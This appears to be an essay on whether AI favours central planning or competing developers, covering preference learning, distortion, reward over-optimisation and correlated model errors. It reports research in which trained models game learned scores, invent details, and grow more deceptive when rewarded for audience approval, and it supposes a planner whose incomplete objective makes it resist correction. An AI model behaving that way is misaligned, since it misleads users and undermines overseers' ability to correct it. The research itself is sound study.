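With ten cafés and α at 0.2, central control requires λ to exceed 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI raises this capacity, C, which lowers the threshold for λ and moves control to the centre.

Some firms used software to centralise decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. By 1991 Walmart's systems were generating each store's orders automatically. The four largest firms' share of American retail has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. These cases show that a head office can run shops from data, but Walmart did so while other chains competed for its customers and suppliers. The model likewise predicts larger firms rather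 than a single firm.

Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local businesses. A franchise's local routines are often already in its manual, while the marketing and supply management skills that are hard to write down sit at headquarters. If AI captures those skills, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility but expect centralisation to win where operations depend heavily on each other.

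Frontier AI development looks suited to central control in some respects. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work together, and AI agents that carry out research leave logs that headquarters can read. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may have an advantage in times of turbulence and innovation, and AI research in 2026 fits that description. They add that rare situations and unusual tastes remain hard for machines to learn.

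Goldfarb's argument also depends on who supplies the AI. He expects AI to spread power only if many people can get it, and he thinks competition between several models would limit how much power their developers gain. A planner who controlled the only advanced models could decide whether café owners got them, so the decentralising effect Goldfarb describes would require the planner's permission. He does not claim that spreading AI widely is always good, since it would also give dangerous tools to more people.

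### A simulated planner with the data already in hand

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two market designs in simulated economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner saw demand with an average error of about 3% and calculated what every sector should produce from a table of how much each needs from the others. In the markets, firms adjusted their output and prices over ten rounds. One market design had steadier prices and larger reserves than the other. A scoring program added up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution.

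The planner's mean loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market design and 0.31 for the other. It won in all 15 economies of the main test and in 100 more that Fernández Salguero generated afterwards. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet, while the better market left 67%.

Most of this advantage probably came from how the program was designed. Only the planner used the production table, and the firms never had to buy supplies from each other. The program assigned the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random, which left 61 sectors without a firm in the economy that Fernández Salguero examined. The planner set a production target for every sector, but no firm could move into an empty one, however high the price there rose.

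The scoring also favoured the planner. The planner had a rule for putting essential goods first, while the markets had no equivalent, such as emergency public purchases. The program also set the planner's rights violations to zero, whatever the planner did. Fernández Salguero points out these flaws himself and concludes that the results do not show that planning is better in reality.

The simulation confirms that the computing objection now matters little. A separate test solved the production equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. The simulation provides almost no evidence on the question Hayek raised, because it gave the planner the production table, every sector's capacity and a summary of hidden local information.

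### Facts that only rivalry produces

Mises's objection is harder to answer with data, because it concerns data that would never exist. A price for a machine emerges when several owners and buyers, each risking their own money, disagree about what it could earn. Without the owners and their bids, there is no price for the planner to discover. Don Lavoie, an economist who revived this side of the debate in the 1980s, emphasised rivalry. Competitors test incompatible guesses, and their profits and losses show which guesses were better. Boettke, Candela and Truitt belong to the same tradition.

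If they are right, AI could extract all the tacit knowledge people hold and a planner would still not know enough. Ova applies the point to an AI planner, which would learn what people want from records of what they chose when they had to pay and give up something else. If the planner abolished prices, it would get no more of these records. Surveys would be a poor substitute, partly because people often don't know how much they want something until they have to give something up for it. Ova offers this as an argument, not a theorem, and accepts that it would fail if someone found a way to reveal preferences without making people choose within a budget.

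A single AI project would be in a much better position than Gosplan. It would still buy electricity at market prices, compete with other industries for engineers and sell to customers who could choose not to buy. Mises's original objection concerned an economy with no prices for machines and factories, so it does not apply to such a project.

The project would lose the information that comes from rival developers. Nobody else would bid for its chips to train a model it had rejected, and customers could not show that another developer's model was better by switching to it. OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute differently, and investors and customers can watch both approaches at once. A planner could imitate this by giving two teams different budgets and instructions, but it would still have to decide which experiments got chips, and no outsider could pay for one it had rejected.

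## Learning the planner's objective from people's choices

Even a planner with every log and sales record would have to use people's choices to estimate what they value, including numbers like the $12 and $8 in the compute example. AI developers do much the same when they train chatbots, so researchers have had several years to study how the method works and how it fails.

### Collect, fit, maximise, repeat

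The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and say which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a *value function*, a model that scores every possible answer (engineers usually call it a reward model). The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. The trained chatbot writes answers unlike any that people have compared, so the developer collects new comparisons and repeats the process.

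The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their values, v_A and v_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B)))

If the two options have equal value, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's value is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The developer uses this relationship in reverse. When people choose A with probability p, the developer estimates that A's value exceeds the other option's by ln(p/(1 − p)).

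A planner could apply the same loop to whole services. It could ask people whether they would rather have a faster coding assistant or a more accurate translator, divide its compute accordingly, and ask again a few months later.

Repeating the loop helps, up to a point. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of it on small language models. They used a larger scoring model in place of human judges, so they could check the chatbot's answers against the preferences it was meant to satisfy. The learned scores became more reliable with each round, especially when each new fit used the comparisons from all earlier rounds. For most versions the gains faded after the third round, and after the fourth the chatbot was still exploiting errors in the scores. Starting each round from the original chatbot was robust, but versions that built on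 the previous round's chatbot often failed to recover from early mistakes. A planner could restart a chatbot this way, but it couldn't do the same with a data centre it had already built.

### What comparisons leave out

Many value functions fit the same choices. Adding 10 to the value of every answer doesn't change the differences between them, so the predictions stay the same. This is harmless when choosing between two answers, but a planner deciding whether a service is worth its cost needs more than differences. Choices also reflect habits and mistakes, not just wants. A pupil who takes chips every day may love them, or may take whatever is nearest to the till. Both explanations fit the canteen's records, but only the first is a good reason to cook more chips.

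Someone who always picks A over B might like it slightly more or much more, and the difference matters most when people disagree. Suppose 100 users compare A and B. Sixty prefer A and would each gain 1 from having it instead of B. The other 40 prefer B and would each gain 5 from having it instead of A. If everyone always chooses their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. But if everyone got B instead of A, the 40 users would gain 200 in total and the other 60 would lose 60, so B is better by 140. Comparisons from a million users in the same proportions would still wrongly favour A.

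*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a company that trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for their studies. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most customers, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

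When developers pool comparisons from people who disagree, the fitted values provably rank options by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Adding an option that nobody ranks first can change the winner. Suppose 60 of 100 users rank A first, B second and C last, while the other 40 rank B first, C second and A last. Without C, A beats B with 60% of comparisons. With C, A still averages 60%, but B averages 70% and wins.

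| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although A still beats it in a direct comparison. B happens to be the better option here, but the planner chose it only because C was on the list. The 60 users can also reverse the result by pretending to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average to 40% and puts A first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that such incentives to misreport are a known weakness of the Borda count.

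They also proved that if each person reliably picks their favourite, no fixed procedure that sees only the anonymous choices can always rank options by average value, even with unlimited comparisons. The fitted ranking does generally match the ranking by average value under some conditions, such as when people's tastes vary at random and in the same way for every option. Pell Grants don't meet this condition, because some students care about them far more than others do.

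### How much value can be lost

A planner can learn more from people who are less consistent. Suppose each of the 100 users follows the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always picking their favourite. The users who gain 1 from A then choose it 73% of the time, while those who gain 5 from B choose it more than 99% of the time. A wins 44% of the comparisons, so the planner correctly picks B. This advantage shrinks as choices become more consistent. If differences in value had twice as much influence on people's choices, A would win 53% of the comparisons and the planner would again wrongly pick A.

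Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this kind of noisy choice to work out how bad the result can get. Their measure is *distortion*, the average value of the best option divided by the average value that a method delivers, in the worst case. With a distortion of 2, people could be getting half of what was available. Each user's values lie between 0 and 1, and a number β describes how closely choices follow them. If every user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

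(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion a method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

For example, suppose β is 5 and a question has many possible answers. A fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every answer then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so a planner cannot pick out the special one, even though its average value is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08. The loss arises because the minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time.

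The standard training method does worse than this limit. Its distortion can reach about β when β is large, and can grow exponentially with β when the developer also keeps the chatbot close to the original. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee by looking for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. Gölz and colleagues note that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, fit the same formula as the standard method. The top model could therefore be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, which is a problem for competing developers who use rankings to decide what to build.

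Real disagreements may be much milder than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, learned which coffees to serve, and tested the result on held-back ratings. They looked at the whole population and at five overlapping groups defined by traits such as age or coffee expertise. When everyone got the same mix of coffees, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group it served worst. A method that could serve different groups differently reduced this to 1.08.

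Nash learning raised the average rating across the population, but it was worse for the worst-served group than handing out the four coffees at random, which scored 1.12. A planner that treats all its users as one public can therefore leave some of them worse off than if it had learned nothing. It can avoid much of this harm by adapting its services to different groups, but only if it knows in advance which groups to look at.

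### Money and time as measures of strength

In a market, the amount people are willing to pay shows how strongly they want something. If the gains of 1 and 5 in the voting example are in dollars, the 60 users would pay up to $60 in total to get A, and the 40 users would pay up to $200 in total to get B. A planner who asked for payment, or held an auction, would correctly choose B.

But bids in dollars favour the rich. Suppose the 60 users who prefer A are rich, and will pay ten times as much as the others for the same benefit. They now offer $10 each, or $600 in total, and A wins although B would still do more good. A planner could correct the bids for income, but it would first have to decide how much more a dollar is worth to a poor user, which it cannot learn from the bids.

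Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose measuring how long people take to choose. They borrow a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence about two options until it passes a threshold in favour of one. The person tends to reach the threshold sooner when the options differ more in value. They prove that choices and response times together are enough to estimate the average difference in value, even when each anonymous person makes only one choice. Their method beat one that used choices alone on simulated data and on data from an experiment in which people chose between earlier and later rewards.

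In its basic form, the method assumes everyone has the same threshold, so it would mistake a hasty person for someone with strong preferences. The usual datasets for training chatbots don't include response times, although collecting them would take almost no effort. People might also start answering faster once they learned that speed gave their choices more weight.

### What mistakes cost in the compute example

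Some mistakes about value are cheap. Suppose the planner with 100 units of compute undervalues every unit of translation by $2, so it thinks that one more unit is worth 6 − 0.1y dollars when the true figure is 8 − 0.1y. It sets

12 − 0.1x = 6 − 0.1y, where x + y = 100

and assigns 80 units to coding and 20 to translation, instead of 70 and 30. The 10 misplaced units cost it only $10 of the possible $790. Doubling the mistake to $4 would quadruple the loss to $40, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Undervaluing both services by $2 would cost nothing, since the difference between them would still be right.

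Leaving a use of compute out of the learned objective can cost much more. Suppose compute can also go to safety testing, where one more unit is worth 9 − 0.1z dollars to society when testing already has z units. The best plan gives 56⅔ units to coding, 16⅔ to translation and 26⅔ to testing. One more unit is then worth about $6.33 in any of the three, and the total value is $843. A planner whose learned objective omits testing still gives 70 units to coding and 30 to translation, which yields $790, or $53 (about 6%) less than the best plan.

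This planner would also resist correction. Its objective counts only coding and translation, and by that measure the better plan is worth $639, so moving to it would look like a loss of $151. More data about coding and translation would make the planner's estimates more precise without revealing what its objective was missing. A market would make the same mistake if nobody paid for testing.

The loss depends on how valuable the missing item is. If the first unit of testing were worth $15 instead of $9, the best total would be $1,122.50, and the planner would lose about 30% of it. A learned objective can easily omit testing, because users comparing two answers cannot see how thoroughly the developer tested the model, and many of the people testing protects never use the model.

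### Pushing a proxy too far

Maximising a learned objective also makes its errors larger. A company that hires the highest scorer out of 100 applicants on an unreliable test tends to hire someone who was both good and lucky. With 1,000 applicants, luck matters more. The same happens when a planner searches a huge number of options for the one with the highest estimated value, because the options it overestimates are more likely to rank first.

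*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example with three possible answers, each with a true quality and a learned score that also rewards something irrelevant.

| Answer | How often the chatbot writes it | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but impressive | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

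The score looks sensible in normal use because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the bad one rarely appears. Now suppose the chatbot writes several drafts and a program keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Drafts | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With a few drafts, the program mostly rejects mediocre answers. With 100, it has an 87% chance of finding the bad one and selecting it. As the number of drafts grows, the score keeps rising, but quality improves at first and then collapses. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking.

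Leo Gao and colleagues measured the pattern in language models in 2023. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount, true quality at first grew with the square root of the distance between the trained model and the original, then stalled or fell. Aouad and colleagues asked how far a developer can safely go with a given amount of data. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

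√(min{K, log M})

where K measures how far the trained model has moved from the original and M is the number of comparisons. Once K is larger than log M, pushing further brings no more real improvement and may do harm.

They tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a large scoring model in place of human judges. The best quality they could reach followed the predicted curve closely. If gains were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise them by only about 40%. One possible advantage of a planner is that it could pool every developer's data. On the same assumption, pooling the data of five developers with a million comparisons each would raise gains by about 6% over what one of them could achieve alone. Pooling might still help in other ways, for instance if the developers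 had different kinds of users.

Writing the criteria down does not remove the problem if the judge is imperfect. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a cheap AI model to judge the answers against written checklists. Every 20 training steps, a stronger AI judge also marked the models' answers to test questions. On the medical test, the score from the cheap judge rose to 72%. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined as training continued for another 360 steps. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

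Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by hiding a random part of each checklist at every step, so the model could not rely on satisfying any one item. For the largest model, hiding about half the items raised the stronger judge's average score on the science test late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell well below its peak.

Training on legal reasoning went worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy on 320 held-out problems dropped by 43 percentage points. After training, the model failed 141 problems it had previously answered correctly and solved only 4 it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

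More encouragingly, Wang, Du and colleagues (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026) found that true quality levelled off instead of collapsing. They credit the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its original version. Even so, 41% to 66% of the improvement in the learned score had no matching gain in quality.

Their experiment also shows how much a chatbot's behaviour can depend on which value function its developer happens to fit. They used two, built on different language models but fitted to comparisons from the same pool. Both predicted 79.8% of new comparisons correctly, so a planner who judged them by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. Chatbots trained on one invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95% before training. Chatbots trained on the other did so in only 17% to 30% of tests, but they stopped answering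 many ordinary factual questions. One left 67% unanswered and another 98%, typically telling users how to look the answer up.

Most of these experiments are weakened by their use of a stand-in for human judgement. Nearly all studies of over-optimisation do this, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use stronger AI models to judge what they report as true quality, and people might judge the same answers more harshly or more kindly. This is less of a concern for the legal study because it counts correct answers.

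### OpenAI's Model Spec

In practice, developers combine learned objectives with written ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published Model Spec as its formal framework for how models should behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should work out what users, developers and OpenAI want and value, instead of simply following instructions to the letter.

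OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules about style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it argues that the right way to answer depends on each user's language, culture and circumstances, and that the user's feedback and the context are the evidence of what that user prefers. The model therefore estimates what the user wants where it once followed a written rule. For example, if someone asks for help comparing job offers, the model may take into account that they once said they wanted predictable hours, but it should state this assumption so that they can correct it. When the model has incomplete information about what people want, OpenAI expects it to use judgement.

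Such estimates can also go wrong if a model learns from users' approval and drifts into flattery. The document guards against this with a rule that the model should not assume users want an answer from a particular point of view just because it thinks they would like to hear it. Users can still ask for such an answer.

The shift towards judgement is only partial. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The new one still consists largely of principles and rules of action. The absolute prohibitions and the basic order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have not changed. thezvi also objects that some of what OpenAI deleted as style guidance, such as an instruction to love humanity, was never about style. OpenAI says its current models do not fully follow the document, and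 that it is exploring new training methods to teach them the document's principles.

OpenAI has relied on learning mainly for behaviour that users can easily correct. Someone who finds an answer too long can ask for a shorter one and get it in seconds. Ratings of ordinary conversations contain much less information about rare disasters, so a planner would also have good reason to keep its most important prohibitions in writing.

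## One learned objective or several competing ones

Like a planner, rival developers have to use proxies such as revenue, ratings and usage to estimate what people value, so the comparison is between one imperfect estimate and several. Having several helps if their errors differ and someone, usually the customer, can take advantage of the differences.

### How much error averaging removes

Suppose k developers each estimate what translation is worth to users. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. At a correlation of 0, one developer's error tells you nothing about another's, and at 1 they all make the same error. The variance of their average, which measures its typical squared error, is this fraction of a single estimate's variance:

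c + (1 − c)/k

With four developers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the fraction of squared error left after averaging is 0.6 + 0.4/4, or 0.7. Averaging therefore removes 30% of the squared error, compared with 75% if the errors were independent. Ten developers would lower the fraction only to 0.64, and adding more could not bring it below 0.6.

In the earlier example with 100 units of compute, undervaluing translation by $2 a unit cost $10, and the loss grew with the square of the error. A planner whose errors have a standard deviation of $2 would therefore lose $10 on average. Now suppose four developers each hold 25 units and divide them in the proportions they think best for everyone. Their combined split is the average of their judgements. The expected loss is $7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and $2.50 if the errors are independent. Averaging doesn't help if all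 four overlook the same use of compute, such as safety testing.

### Biases that cancel out

Developers also have interests of their own. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a user can do well with several AI models whose developers all want something different from what she wants. Their condition is that her values lie close to the *convex hull* of the developers' values, which means that some weighted average of the developers' values comes close to hers. Let U₁ to U_k be the values that the k developers place on an outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let u be the user's value. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant b, such that for every outcome

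|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + b − u| ≤ ε

The number ε is the largest remaining gap. No single developer has to be close to the user.

Their main example is a doctor who consults AI models backed by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also to sell its own drugs. Suppose three companies each have one drug and add 0.3 to its value. An equal average of the three adds 0.1 to every drug's value, which leaves the drugs' ranking unchanged, so ε is zero.

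Averaging does not cancel a bias that all the companies share. If the doctor can also wait and see, the average overrates every drug by 0.1 compared with waiting, because no company inflates the value of waiting. The best choice of b divides this error evenly between the drugs and waiting, so ε is 0.05.

### What the theorems guarantee

In the model, each developer commits to how its AI will behave, and the user then responds as well as she can. Collina and colleagues study *Nash equilibria*, in which no developer could gain by changing only its own AI. They compare the user's result with what she would get from a perfectly aligned AI, whose developer shares her values exactly.

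One theorem applies to a user who consults every AI before deciding. If a perfectly aligned AI could have led her to the best decision, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would have with that AI. The doctor who can wait would lose at most 0.1.

Another theorem allows for a less rational user, who reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the option that looks best. She still does nearly as well as she would with full information if her knowledge and the AIs' knowledge overlap in a certain way and the conversations are long enough. With ten options, even if ε is zero, the formula guarantees a result within 0.2 of the best only after more than a billion billion billion rounds. Real conversations could do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

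The remaining theorem most closely matches how businesses buy AI. The user tests every AI, chooses the one that serves her best and uses only that one. In every equilibrium she is again at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned AI, and this time the theorem needs no assumptions about what each party knows.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user were more than 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned AI. Any developer could then get her to switch by offering that AI. In equilibrium none of them wants to, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one the aligned AI would produce. The current outcome must therefore also score at least as high on any weighted average of the developers' values. One such average is within ε of the user's own values, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off. Nobody has to know the weights for this to work, which is an advantage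 over any scheme in which a planner calculates the right mix.

The guarantee depends on the condition, which Collina and colleagues suggest could hold because every developer aims at the user's values and makes random errors. By their formula, if there are 100 combinations of action and circumstance, 415 independently built AIs are enough for a 95% chance that their simple average comes within 0.1 of the user's values for every combination. Fewer might be enough, but the frontier has about five large American developers, and their errors are not independent. The model also gives all users the same values, so in a real market the condition would have to hold for each kind of user separately.

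### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues looked for such weighted averages in three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they told a language model to answer as an ordinary person and used its ratings as the user's values. They made 100 "AIs" by rewording the instructions to the same model. The best weighted average of the 100 had a squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single AI. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, they used the average ratings of real viewers as the target. The best weighted average reduced the error by 71%, or by 75% when the weights did not have to add up to 1.

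The test on OpinionQA is better because it uses real people's answers to American opinion surveys and nine existing language models. Weighted combinations of the models again matched individual respondents better than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

The choice of weights matters, since a simple average of the AIs did worse on MovieLens than the best single one. The researchers fitted the weights to the target's own ratings, then checked them on ratings they had held back. A planner could do the same only if it had a trustworthy sample of what people value.

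In simulated markets of up to six developers, where the user picks one AI, she always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often better. In most cases, adding a second developer brought a significant gain, so a market might not need many rivals to get much of the benefit of competition.

### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model simulated an audience of twenty people, who compared two messages at a time and picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained each writing model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments.

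In their summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model, so 6.3% more sales means the trained model won 56.3% of direct contests. Some of the pairs also mix results from different models or training methods. For example, the election gain is Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation is Qwen's. The following table pairs results from the same model and uses only the version trained on comments.

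| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Training for the audience's approval made false claims more common in five of the six rows, even though the instructions told the models to be truthful. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate, and most messages still contained no false claims. The gains also carried over to people in the one case that El and Zou checked, where human judges preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

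The two papers are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about the customer. The user in the theorems knows how each AI behaves and draws correct conclusions from what it tells her, so a developer can win her only by serving her better. The simulated shoppers saw only two pitches, so the model that invented the silicone had an advantage. A market for AI services probably contains both kinds of customer. A programmer can run code an AI wrote and see whether it works, but someone who asks about a rash may never learn whether the answer was right.

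False claims also create a shared bias, like the drug companies' preference for treatment over waiting. Every seller gains from exaggerating its own product, so averaging over sellers doesn't remove the exaggeration.

The experiment is weaker evidence about competition between companies than its title suggests. Each contest during training was between two messages from the same model, and a monopoly that trained on its audience's approval would have taught its model the same habits. The case against competition is that it leaves developers less free to ignore that approval. A planner would be freer to ignore it, but might also want popularity.

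### How alike the leading models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 AI models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Having the same developer raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points, and by about 7 points in a larger dataset of 349 models. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Competition on accuracy may therefore make developers' models more alike.

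Developers increasingly use AI judges to choose the better of two answers, and models learn their objectives from those choices, so errors in these judgments matter most here. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies. On a general test, the three judges were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a safety test, they were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60. With a correlation of 0.60, three judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

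Other tasks give similar or higher figures. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' estimates of unknown quantities, which makes 30 estimates worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging four forecasters would remove 60% of the squared error if their errors had a correlation of 0.2, but only 17% if the correlation were 0.77.

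*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found exceptions. On 62 tasks, Claude's and Gemini's deviations from the expected answers correlated at only 0.12, while those of eight other models correlated with each other at 0.90 on average. In that test, adding Gemini to Claude would have helped far more than adding the other seven models to any one of the eight.

The evidence on open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models' answers to the same creative prompts had average similarity scores of 71% to 82%, and warned that combining models might not bring real diversity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) replied that answers to the same prompt score about 70% to 72% even when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a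 river and comparing it to a thief. It still found some convergence, but less than the original figures imply. Neither paper compares models with people, who might also mostly write about rivers when asked for a metaphor about time.

### Could a planner train several models?

If the benefit of competition were only statistical, a planner could get it by training several differently built models and combining their judgements. The planner would have to pay to train each model, but a market also pays for several.

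The correlations above suggest that this would work about as well as having separate companies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) and *Hidden Clones* (2026) both compared models from the same family, which usually come from one developer, with models from different families. *Hidden Clones* studied models that answer questions about images. The table applies the formula for four models to both papers' results and to those of Hossain and colleagues. The figures are only approximate because the models' answers were right or wrong, not numerical estimates.

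| Task | Correlation, different families | Error left after averaging four | Correlation, same family | Error left after averaging four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 57% | 0.40 | 55% |
| Mixed questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 59% | 0.53 | 65% |
| Harder questions (Chen) | 0.38 | 54% | 0.40 | 55% |
| Questions about images (*Hidden Clones*) | 0.53 | 65% | 0.67 | 75% |

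Separate developers do better in three of the four rows, but by at most about 10 percentage points. The planner might close the gap by designing families to make different mistakes, which nobody did here. The tests on ETHICS and MovieLens also favour the planner, because all 100 AIs in each came from rewording instructions, which a single developer could easily do.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Employers used AI models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When every employer used the same model, many more applicants got no interviews than when employers picked models at random. Using several models from one company, or the latest model from each of five companies, was only somewhat worse than picking at random. The number of different models mattered much more than the number of companies behind them.

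The planner would have to make its models truly different, however. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a judge that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The second copy added only about a tenth as much information as an independent judge would have. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges on the general test, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the safety test, it raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 67% to 71%. On the general test, though, a vote among only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was slightly more accurate than the larger group's, at 93% against 92%.

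Voting can also throw away good answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong mostly gave the same wrong answer. Customers who could recognise the best model would do better by choosing it than by accepting a planner's vote, although a planner with reliable test questions could choose it too.

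Some failures would occur under either arrangement. Chen found that all 67 models in one test, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, whereas their pairwise correlations implied only 2.3%. The estimate is based on only 17 problems, but it suggests that the correlation c can understate the risk that every model fails on the same problem.

A planner would find it harder to reproduce the rivalry in the theorems. Collina and colleagues use the example of a judge advised by a prosecutor and a defence lawyer to show why different objectives alone are not enough. The defendant is guilty with a probability of two-thirds, and the judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets points only for convictions and the defence lawyer only for acquittals, but each gets more when the verdict is correct, and their points add up to the judge's.

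If each lawyer acts as though the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the odds alone. The defence lawyer presents evidence that leads the judge to acquit every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, so the judge averages 1.67 points. If each lawyer takes the other into account, the theorem guarantees the judge the full 2 points.

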